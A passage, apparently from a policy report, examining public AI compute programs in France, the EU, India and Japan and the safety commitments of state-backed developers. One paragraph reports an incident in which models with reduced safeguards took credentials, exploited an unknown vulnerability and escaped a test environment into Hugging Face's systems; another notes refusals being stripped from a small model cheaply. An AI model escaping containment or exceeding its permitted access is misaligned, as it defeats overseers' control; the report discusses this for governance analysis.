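The agreement does help with testing in one respect, because a customer that runs a model on its own machines can attack it as often as it likes without the developer watching or limiting requests. INESIA, France's evaluation institute, can do the same with the many Mistral models whose weights are public. In both cases the tests would come after Mistral had finished the model, and for open-weight models they might come after publication. Anthropic's promise in June to let American government partners test certain models before broad release goes further than anything France is known to have obtained from Mistral.

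France could ask for more, since public bodies are among Mistral's shareholders, compute customers and users. But Bpifrance wants its investment to grow and the ministry wants useful software, and neither is responsible for finding out whether the next model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Access to the public machines

Jean Zay is much smaller than Mistral's cluster. Its most recent upgrade added 1,456 H100 processors. A single project using all of them at 40 percent utilisation would take about 200 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The best-known model trained on Jean Zay is BLOOM, an open-weight language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022. It has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9×10^23 operations, or 4 percent of the threshold.

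GENCI, the public company that allocates time on Jean Zay, provides it free for open research. Academic and industrial researchers can apply at any time for small projects. For large projects, they apply through twice-yearly calls in which scientists judge the proposals. In return, users must publish their results and acknowledge the machine.

The European machines have a wider group of users. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It also oversees the "AI factories", centres that combine AI computing with help for start-ups and small companies. EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with investment of €2.6 billion. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing power as 24,000 H100s. One team using the whole machine could reach 10^25 operations in 12 days.

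In practice, teams get much less. Industrial users apply to EuroHPC for one of three levels of access to the AI factories: up to 5,000 processor-hours, up to 50,000, or more. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 hours supply about 7×10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Scientific users have to publish, much as on Jean Zay, while industrial users generally report to EuroHPC on their project and can keep the results for commercial use.

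| | Jean Zay | EuroHPC machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Academic and industrial researchers doing open research | Researchers, companies and public bodies in participating countries |
| Price | Free for open research | Free for research and for start-ups and small companies |
| Duty afterwards | Publish results and acknowledge the machine | Publish scientific work; report on industrial projects |
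| Review | Scientific merit, before the project starts | Scientific merit or innovation, before the project starts |

Both schemes review the project beforehand, but neither is set up to test the resulting model. The duty to publish is good for science, but it favours releasing results whether or not anyone has checked them. BLOOM's licence forbids a number of harmful uses. The researchers chose those restrictions themselves, and a licence can't physically prevent misuse by anyone who has downloaded the weights.

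Small allocations reduce this problem for models trained from scratch, but not much for adapted models. The trial in *Thomson* that suppressed a small model's refusals took two processor-hours, so the lowest level of EuroHPC access would cover about 2,500 such trials. Reviewers might find such a project odd if applicants described it honestly, but its size alone would not draw attention.

### The gigafactory tender

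The gigafactories would be the first European public program large enough for frontier-scale training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 percent in October 2025, compared with nearly three quarters for American companies. EuroHPC wants to select four medium and three large projects. The minimum sizes come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026):

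| Project | Minimum size (H100-equivalents) | EU money per project | Time to 10^26 FLOP using every processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first phase | 25,000 | €100 million | 116 days |
| Medium, full size | 75,000 | up to €500 million in total | 39 days |
| Large, first phase | 40,000 | €200 million | 72 days |
| Large, full size | 100,000 | up to €1 billion in total | 29 days |

(The times assume 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and all processors working as one cluster.)

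National governments must at least match the EU's money. France's €100 million exactly matches the EU's contribution to the first phase of one medium project. Here too, only a small part of the headline figure is committed, about €1 billion of the €30 billion according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The other €4 billion that the EU might contribute depends on its budget for 2028 onwards.

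The EU can contribute at most 17 percent of what a project spends on computing equipment. The winning consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, the building and the running costs. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) aptly describes the public money as guaranteed demand, because public authorities promise to buy computing time for five years and start paying only once the site is working.

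As a rough estimate, if an H100-hour costs €2, the first €200 million of EU and national money for a medium project pays for 100 million hours, or about 1.4×10^26 operations over five years. Half of this is for ready-made AI services, which leaves about 7×10^25 for developing and running models. A large project would have about 1.7×10^26 for the same purpose, so one training run of 10^26 operations would use more than half of it. EuroHPC asks operators to try to provide a single undivided block of processors for very heavy jobs, such as training a foundation model. A government could therefore back one frontier-scale run this way, but that would leave little computing time for the researchers and small companies the program is meant to serve.

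#### Security and safety in the scoring

Under the EuroHPC tender, each operator must screen everyone who asks for access, including the customers of any American cloud company that rents part of the site. If a user from outside the EU might raise concerns about European security or strategic interests, a public governance body must approve the agreement first. This body also monitors what types of users the site has. Operators must comply with the AI Act and add protection for sensitive work such as defence research.

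These requirements count for little in the scoring. Security, trustworthiness and user support share 15 of the 100 technical points, and the technical score makes up 40 percent of the first-stage total, so they are worth 6 percent of that total. Speed in training and running models is also worth 6 percent, and the criterion for European added value, which includes strategic autonomy, is worth 12 percent. Unlike Korea's contest, the tender has a minimum mark for each criterion, and EuroHPC will reject a bid that gets fewer than 9 of the 15 points for security, trustworthiness and user support.

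None of the scored criteria covers testing models trained at the site for dangerous capabilities. Under the closest provision, the ready-made services should include guardrails and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act. These are products for users, and a developer training its own model could ignore them. Screening could identify a buyer linked to a hostile state, but a reputable French start-up would pass easily, whatever its model could do. The American chip rules for the Gulf have the same weakness.

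#### The position in late 2026

EuroHPC launched the tender in July with a deadline of 12 November and planned to choose the winners in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). By 22 October it had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This suggests that companies found it hard to arrange the financing and partners in three and a half months. It doesn't prove that they had lost interest, because bidders for a project costing €4 to €5 billion have good reason to wait until the last few days.

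The schedule had already slipped. In late 2025, the post on the OECD's website still forecast five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for first operations, and the first phase requires at most 40,000 H100-equivalents per project. Running all 40,000 for six months would provide about 2.5×10^26 operations, half of what Grok 4 took and about an eightieth of the LessWrong forecast for a frontier run in 2028.

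## India and Japan: subsidised access for many developers

Under the EU's gigafactory tender, companies build data centres and governments buy computing time in them. India has used a similar arrangement since 2025, on a smaller scale and for hundreds of users. Japan's economy ministry subsidises selected developers' computing costs. Both approaches help many teams, but few get enough compute for a large training run.

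### How India obtains its processors

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion). About ₹46 billion of this is for compute, according to a Hindustan Times article carried by Magzter. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the mission. It gets most of its capacity by inviting data-centre companies to bid for the right to supply subsidised users, rather than by buying chips.

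MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes the first round of bidding. Nineteen companies applied, and ten passed the technical review. They quoted hourly prices for each type of chip they offered. The lowest bid set the price for that type, and the other bidders could supply it only if they matched that price. The arrangement lasts three years, with a possible fourth. The mission pays up to 40 percent of an eligible user's bill.

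The H100 version best suited to large training clusters cost ₹170 an hour on demand, or ₹130 with a one-year reservation. Across all chip types, the average lowest bid was ₹115, according to a parliamentary answer from the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house. The 40 percent subsidy reduces that to ₹69, close to the ₹65 (about 70 US cents) the government now advertises. The discounts in MeitY's press release are less reliable. The release lists a market price of ₹480 an hour for one of these H100s but ₹11,208 for eight, nearly three times as much per processor, so the advertised 88 percent saving on an eight-processor server depends on a very high reference price.

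Some of the processor counts include chips that companies have promised but not installed. The mission's original target was 10,000. In the first round, companies offered 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the newer H200s, according to *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026). By March 2025, 14,517 were available at the lowest price. *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (Outlook Business) reported that the approved total had reached 34,333 by June, with about 17,300 installed. A year later, the total had passed 38,000, according to *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026).

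Many of these processors have been idle. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, counted 15,114 in use by just over 300 portal users in February 2026, and suggested that bureaucracy was delaying access. In October a senior official told Business Standard that demand in India was too low. Both explanations may be right, since rules that make processors hard to use also reduce demand for them. One consultant interviewed by Singh complained of a seven-day limit on leases, which is risky for anyone whose fine-tuning run might take longer. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of the available chips suit inference better than frontier training.

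The government has responded by guaranteeing demand, much as the EU plans to. In the latest round, it will buy five years of time on 10,000 more processors from the winning bidders and pass it on to applicants. Those 438 million processor-hours would cost about ₹50 billion at the earlier average price, which is more than the mission's entire original compute budget. The government will therefore need more money, cheaper chips or a smaller purchase than the official described.

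The government is also likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates. This should keep the suppliers in business until Indian demand grows. It also means a program meant to equip Indian developers may help finance data centres where foreign companies train their models.

### Who can use them

Researchers, students, start-ups, small firms and government bodies can apply through the mission's portal. IndiaAI requires a researcher to have, for example, at least 150 citations or a publication in a sufficiently prominent journal. A start-up needs government recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. These tests screen out applicants with no record in the field, but they reveal little about what an applicant might do with a capable model.

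After officials verify an applicant's documents, the applicant submits a project proposal with a technical approach, an intended impact and an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 processor-hours. A committee reviews larger requests once a month, so those applicants wait two to six weeks for a decision. The portal also has an end-user policy. Its published security measures, which include multi-factor authentication and regular audits, mainly help to keep unauthorised people off the machines.

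By August 2026 India's government had approved 237 subsidised projects with a total of 9.3 million processor-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 hours per project. The total evidently excludes the largest known allocation, to the start-up Sarvam AI, which was nearly twice as large as the total itself.

### Sarvam AI and BharatGen

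The mission selects developers of foundation models separately. It issued a call for proposals in January 2025 and received 506. It chose Sarvam first, in April 2025, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. By February 2026 it had chosen twelve developers, and by August it had approved twenty proposals, eight of them for small language models.

Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, these could perform about 2.6×10^25 operations, which is more than twice the EU's threshold and a quarter of the threshold in California and Korea. Each of the three finalists in Korea's contest can perform about half as many operations with its processors during the current five-month round.

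By August 2026 Sarvam had launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one probably used only part of the allocation, since Sarvam also needed compute for experiments, a second language model and speech models. Even if every parameter is active for every token, training the larger model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6.3×10^24 operations, and it would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

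*From Proposals to Products*, an analysis by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, compares Sarvam's larger model with two open-weight models of about the same size, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI. These are reasonable comparisons for an Indian company to choose, but both models were well behind the frontier by 2026. Every Indian and Japanese model on the Artificial Analysis index in August scored below Korea's Motif 3. Sarvam's main selling point is its coverage of Indian languages, which a general index hardly measures.

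#### What the state paid and what it may own

In PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), the government values its support for Sarvam at ₹2.47 billion (roughly $27 million). That is about ₹138 per processor-hour, almost exactly the lowest six-month bid for H100s, so the figure seems to be the full price of the compute. Outlook Business reports a subsidy of ₹987 million, or 40 percent of the ₹2.47 billion.

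Accounts differ on who paid the rest. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes a person familiar with the program as saying that foundation-model developers get all their compute free. According to another PIB note, a mix of grants and equity covers up to 25 percent. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has called the arrangement "compute-for-equity", so the state may have granted part of the compute and taken shares for the remainder.

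The government will probably hold only a small stake in Sarvam. Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reports that the government expected to hold 1 to 2 percent as part of a $300 million funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 to $30 million, roughly what the processors cost, and would give the government little say over when Sarvam releases a model. The round is also about eleven times as large as the government's support, so a threat to withhold future processors would worry Sarvam less than it would have in 2025.

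The government has more influence as a customer. Sarvam is building a system to provide voice services and detect fraud for the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme. The system will run on the authority's own machines. A mistake by the system could cause serious harm even though its model is far behind the frontier.

BharatGen, another of the selected developers, is a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. It has launched multilingual foundation models and is developing models that handle more than text. Like Sarvam, it emphasises Indian languages, but it grew out of a public university rather than a venture-funded company. The government could probably attach safety conditions to BharatGen's support more easily than to Sarvam's, since a university-led group has fewer private investors to turn to.

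### The conditions in India's call for models

The newspaper Janmabhumi printed the call's English text in full. It sets out the following terms:

| Subject | Term in the January 2025 call |
|---|---|
| Milestones | The mission pays in stages as the developer reaches agreed milestones |
| Legal form | The team must become a company within 30 days of selection, unless it already is one |
| Data | Models should be trained on diverse Indian data, and the developer must follow data-protection law |
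| Ownership | The developer keeps the intellectual property |
| State use | The government gets a perpetual licence for public use |
| State equity | Possible after the initial funding, by mutual agreement |
| Ethics | The proposal must cover fairness, bias, transparency and privacy |
| Publication of weights | No duty |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No duty |
| Incident reporting | No duty |
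| State access before release | No duty |

Selected developers also sign funding or investment agreements, which may add to these terms. Applicants to the call submit a plan to evaluate and maintain the model that covers performance, changing needs and new data. A developer could write and follow such a plan without checking whether the model can help someone write malicious software. MeitY announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the same event as the call, but the institute has no role in it.

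Sarvam later pledged to use permissive licences, after the entrepreneur Paras Chopra and others asked why its taxpayer-funded model would be closed when privately funded start-ups were publishing theirs. Abhishek Singh, who was running the mission, announced that all the language models it sponsored would be openly available, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*. Open release gives the public more for its money. But as in Korea, the government encouraged developers to publish weights before it required any safety test for publication.

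Two existing terms could support testing. The perpetual licence should give the government a copy of each finished model, and a public body could reasonably argue that examining it counts as public use. Milestone payments are more useful because they apply during development. The mission could make a safety evaluation one of the milestones and hold back the next payment until the developer completes it.

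### Japan: GENIAC and shared machines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024 and runs it with NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. They help developers find computing capacity, subsidise its cost, and run a community where developers can share experience.

Japan offers support in cycles, the first three of which ran from February to August 2024, October 2024 to April 2025, and August 2025 to March 2026. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced the fourth in June. Developers therefore have six to eight months per cycle to produce results, about as long as Sarvam had its processors.

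The recipients include some of Japan's best-known AI companies. Sakana AI took part in the first cycle, as did a subsidiary of Preferred Networks, which trained PLaMo-100B. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training it took about 1.2×10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold.

Many other recipients build specialised models. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program*, from an earlier cycle, includes projects on anime production, pharmaceutical work, real-time speech and reading unstructured forms. In May 2026, METI and NEDO also chose nine projects to prepare manufacturing and other data for use in AI, and two to build foundation models for robots, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). Funding specialised projects is a sensible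 way to use Japan's industrial strengths, but it isn't an attempt to match the leading American laboratories.

GENIAC's subsidies come from a larger research project on communications infrastructure. METI's June announcement gives the project period, fiscal year 2026, and describes what recipients get. Recipients' duties would normally be in NEDO's call and grant terms, so the announcement doesn't show whether they must publish results, test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents. METI selects a new group each cycle, so it could change the terms for the next one without reopening existing grants.

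Japan also has a public supercomputer for AI called ABCI, run by the state research institute AIST. The version that opened in January 2025 has 6,128 H200 processors. One team using all of them at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10^25 operations in 47 days and 10^26 in about 15 months. Researchers and companies share the machine, so a single project is unlikely to have all of it for that long.

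### What spreading compute does

Dividing compute among many users limits the size of any one training run. The table converts India's allocations into operations, assuming every processor is an H100 running at 40 percent utilisation. Many of the mission's chips are slower, so the figures for ordinary projects are probably too high.

| Indian allocation | Processor-hours | Operations | Share of the EU threshold (10^25) |
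|---|---|---|---|
| Largest automatically approved request | about 5,000 | 7×10^21 | 0.07% |
| Average of the 237 projects | 39,000 | 6×10^22 | 0.6% |
| All 237 projects combined | 9.3 million | 1.3×10^25 | 130% |
| Sarvam, six months | 17.9 million | 2.6×10^25 | 260% |
| 10,000 new processors, five years | 438 million | 6.3×10^26 | 6,300% |

The 237 projects together have barely enough compute to train one model above the EU's threshold. No law based on training compute would cover a typical project. Regulators can accept this for teams that train small models from scratch, because those models are unlikely to be dangerous.

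That assumption is weaker for teams that adapt someone else's model. A consultant told Singh that fine-tuning accounts for about a quarter of demand for the mission's processors and inference for 60 percent, with only a small part coming from companies training large models over long periods. India's portal automatically approves requests about as large as EuroHPC's lowest level of access, which provides more than enough compute to remove a small model's refusals. Applicants must still describe a project, but no committee reviews the description.

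Inference can be risky too. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain capable models. They cite an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A start-up running a downloaded model on subsidised processors can make the same mistake, and may have no staff responsible for detecting it.

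Spreading compute across many developers therefore gives a regulator more organisations to track. Korea's ministry can question its three finalists individually. India has twenty foundation-model proposals and 237 other projects, while Japan has 16 new GENIAC projects plus those from earlier cycles. Examining every one for dangerous capabilities would waste scarce expertise, since most are building tools such as speech recognition or farming software. The regulator needs a way to find the few that are adapting a very capable model or working in areas such as hacking or biology.

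IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, has columns for each recipient's name and organisation, the number and type of processors, the supplier, the subsidy and the project's length. An official could use it to spot an unusually large allocation before training finishes. It has no column for the model a developer starts from or for what the finished model is meant to do, though applicants describe their plans in their proposals. Customers, including foreign ones, who rent the same suppliers' processors at commercial rates have no reason to appear in it.

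### Moves towards a single large project

India's program is already more concentrated than its number of users suggests. The register lists a total subsidy of ₹13.3 billion. At the average price of ₹115, the 237 projects' hours would cost the government about ₹1.1 billion even if it paid for them in full, so most of the subsidy has probably gone to the foundation-model developers. If the government paid Sarvam's price in full, the remaining ₹12.2 billion would buy about 1.3×10^26 operations. India may have allocated enough compute for one model to pass California's threshold, but it has divided that compute among up to twenty developers.

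Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that India's government should concentrate its processors on "a few deserving players", because the advantages of scale grow disproportionately at the frontier. Subbarao would instead give researchers in areas such as Indian languages and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and give start-ups more as they produce results. He also thinks that shortages of data and frontier researchers would limit India even if it had 50,000 H100s. Developers in the Gulf have far more chips than they have used for their own models, which supports his view.

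The latest procurement round continues the broad approach, since start-ups, researchers and others will apply for time as they need it. A larger change may come from the National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, which the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) describes as a central government fund of ₹200 billion, a little over $2 billion and nearly twice the mission's whole budget. At Sarvam's price for H100 time, the whole fund would buy about 2×10^27 operations, roughly four times the compute used for Grok 4. Spending it all on one developer would be politically difficult. Jagran reports a request for Punjab to receive a fair share, including for models that help with farming, water management and the Punjabi language.

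Indian states are also backing large sites. Odisha is working with Sarvam on a 50-megawatt AI centre, and Tamil Nadu is working with the company on a research park with a 20-megawatt data centre. Judging by Noetra's and Nvidia's designs, 50 megawatts could power 10,000 to 20,000 Rubin processors, at least as many as Korea plans for its frontier project. The Odisha centre is meant to support mining, industrial safety and job training in the Odia language, but a cluster of that size could also train a much larger model than any Sarvam has released.

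Japan has gone further towards concentrating its support. It still funds many developers through GENIAC, but it has also offered up to 1 trillion yen ($6 to $7 billion) to the robotics venture Noetra. That is nearly twice what Korea intends to invest in its frontier project. The support comes to about $230,000 for each of Noetra's 27,500 planned processors, close to the $285,000 per processor Korea has budgeted. The similarity suggests both budgets cover much more than chips.

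METI would find Noetra easier to supervise than dozens of GENIAC recipients, because one company would control the training run and depend heavily on public money. But if Noetra shares its pretrained weights as planned, many smaller projects could each adapt a much stronger model than they could have trained with their own allocations.

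## Which state-backed developers have made safety commitments

None of the six countries appears to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities in return for public compute, so the developers' own promises matter more. The most detailed date from 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, when Britain and Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government called this a world first because the signatories included American, Chinese and Middle Eastern companies. Korea helped secure the pledge 13 months before it launched its contest for public processors.

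### What the Seoul signatories promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains eight commitments. Signatories agree to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples. The thresholds should be clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. Signatories decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back down. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

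Signatories also promised to tell the public how they carry out these commitments, except where the information is dangerous or commercially sensitive. They agreed to share those details "as appropriate" with trusted bodies, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. For a state-backed developer, that government is also a funder, customer or shareholder. Korea's science ministry could cite this promise to ask Naver for unpublished test results without making a new rule. The UAE has no such claim on OpenAI, even if OpenAI runs its models in Abu Dhabi, because OpenAI is headquartered in the United States.

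The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. No state-backed developer in the six countries has a model that matches the best of 2026. On a strict reading, a signatory could stay a year behind the leaders indefinitely and never have to assess its models. The duty to publish a framework is easier to check because it had a deadline.

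### Who signed

Four more companies joined later, and the UK government last updated the official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. An older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the other eight signatories. Six of them, including Mistral AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for on-device AI.

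Naver, Samsung, G42, TII and Mistral are among the twenty signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, HUMAIN and Sarvam AI have not signed, nor has any Japanese developer. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, has not signed either, although its K2-V2 model took more compute to train than TII's Falcon 180B.

The table omits Samsung, which has invested in Mistral but does not appear to receive public compute for its own models. The last column lists what each developer has agreed to report, because evidence of test results is much harder to find.

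| Developer | State support | Seoul commitments | Frontier safety framework | Agreed reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Up to 256 B200s for a cybersecurity model | Signed | August 2024, new version July 2026 | Regular public progress reports |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | About 1,000 B200s each | Not signed | None in METR's count | Technical reports and training logs for the contest |
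| G42 | Investment partner of an Abu Dhabi state fund | Signed | February 2025 | Annual transparency report |
| TII | Government research body | Signed | None in METR's count | General Seoul promise only |
| MBZUAI | Trains models with G42 | Not signed | None in METR's count | None identified |
| HUMAIN | Owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Not signed | None in METR's count | None identified |
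| Mistral AI | Public shareholders and a defence agreement | Signed | None in METR's count | Framework for the EU AI Office |
| Sarvam AI | 4,096 H100s for six months | Not signed | None in METR's count | None identified |
| Noetra and GENIAC recipients | Up to 1 trillion yen for Noetra, subsidised compute for the others | Not signed | None in METR's count | None identified |

By December 2025, two of the four signatories in the table had published a framework. The other two, Mistral and TII, were ten months late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also lists both among the companies that had not kept their promise to publish one.

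Some companies that didn't sign the Seoul list have joined other pledges. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists LG AI Research among the companies that made promises about deceptive AI content in elections. A general reluctance to sign pledges therefore doesn't explain its absence from the Seoul list. The British and Korean governments may never have asked it to sign.

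### What the other pledges require

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more than the Seoul text. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which probably include at least one of Mistral's.

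METR quotes the main measures, which require a developer to consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk it identifies, the developer must define measurable levels, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It may continue developing or selling the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Its testers must use the best available methods to draw out the model's full capabilities, so that a model doesn't pass merely because they prompted it poorly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that these duties apply throughout the model's life, starting before it goes on the market.

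According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories of the Code give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Mistral may have given the office a thorough framework that the public has not seen. That would satisfy the Code but not Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish a framework.

#### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and the OECD now runs a voluntary reporting scheme for it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks organisations how they look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse before and after deployment. It also asks whether they use red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, whether outsiders do this work and, if so, whether a national safety institute took part.

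A developer that files a report has to describe its practices but doesn't have to adopt any particular one. It could tick only the box for internal red teaming and still answer the question. The scheme may be most useful in Japan, where no developer has signed the Seoul commitments and reports would at least give officials something to compare. Officials can't use the reports to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

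#### The Paris Call

President Macron's office published the newest pledge, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. The Dutch government posted the same text the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text opens by describing a shared responsibility to make advanced AI safe and widely available, and acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

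Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories include France, Canada, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. The pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak.

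That criticism seems fair about testing, because Mistral could keep its promise without arranging any outside tests if it judged none appropriate. The promise of shutdown mechanisms is more specific but fits Mistral's business badly, because the company can't switch off downloaded copies of its open-weight models. Any safeguards for those copies have to be in place before release.

### What the companies' own documents contain

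Signing a safety commitment matters less than what a company then writes down and does. Documents from G42, Naver and the Korean telecoms company KT show how much companies differ in their follow-through.

#### G42

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). METR quotes the framework's two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that are much more damaging. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that might cause critical damage. When testing models against these thresholds, G42 commits to fine-tuning them and giving them tools, to get past refusals and avoid underestimating their capabilities. It may also test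 Arabic or Hindi models in those languages.

G42's framework assigns each model one of four levels of safeguards against misuse and one of four levels of security against theft. G42 must restrict deployment if it can't provide the required safeguards, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't provide the required security. In its online summary, G42 mentions possible open-source release only at the lowest security level, for models that pose no significant security risk. None of the public compute programs is known to impose a similar test before a developer publishes weights.

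The main omission from G42's safety commitments is loss of control, since the company lists autonomous operation only as a possible later addition. The thresholds also leave G42 a good deal of room to judge what counts as critical damage.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation SaferAI, gave G42's framework 24 percent, the third-highest of twelve scores, behind Anthropic's 34 and OpenAI's 33. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding standard that partly explains the low marks. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 says it also had help from METR, which later assessed the framework too. The scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had promised.

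G42 promised annual external reviews and an annual transparency report, which are the best ways to check whether it follows its framework. It is less clear which models the framework covers. G42 released K2 Think with MBZUAI, which has made no such commitment, so the framework might cover a joint model like this only if G42 treats it as its own.

#### Naver

Naver's first framework (Naver, 2024) briefly covered the severe risks of loss of control, which it defined as AI severely disempowering humanity, and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example. Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. It would offer some special-purpose systems only to authorised users and would not deploy the riskiest ones. METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting development in the framework, and Stelling and colleagues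 scored it at 10 percent.

On 7 July 2026 Naver replaced its earlier framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which is about services such as shopping agents rather than the underlying models. Naver now sorts risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the wider "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). It then rates each service by its field, how widely people use it and how much harm it could do. The riskiest services get an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards.

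| | G42, 2025 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, as an example of misuse | Not mentioned |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Not among the named risks | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Possible later addition | Yes | Not mentioned |
| What stops a release | Inadequate safeguards | A "high risk" rating | No stated condition |

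Naver has some good reasons for the change. Its products increasingly combine several models, including other companies', and a model that is safe on its own can cause harm in the wrong service. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) describes the new version as an expansion. Naver's internal oversight is also more developed, with an AI Safety Center set up in March 2026 and a board that has the final say on safety matters.

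However, the new version is weaker as a framework for severe risks. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain changes in their approach, but Naver explains only why it turned to services, not why the framework no longer covers loss of control. Naver also says it checks whether a service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't state what those standards are or what happens if the service fails to meet them.

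This is more serious because, two months later, Naver Cloud's consortium won the government's cybersecurity contract, which includes the offensive model. Under the 2024 rules, Naver would have had to restrict a special-purpose system like that to authorised users, or not deploy it if it was rated "high risk". The 2026 rules have no equivalent requirement. Naver may well have drafted them without the contract in mind, and the contract may contain limits. Still, Naver has no cyber threshold, although it has the most obvious need for one among the Korean signatories.

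#### KT

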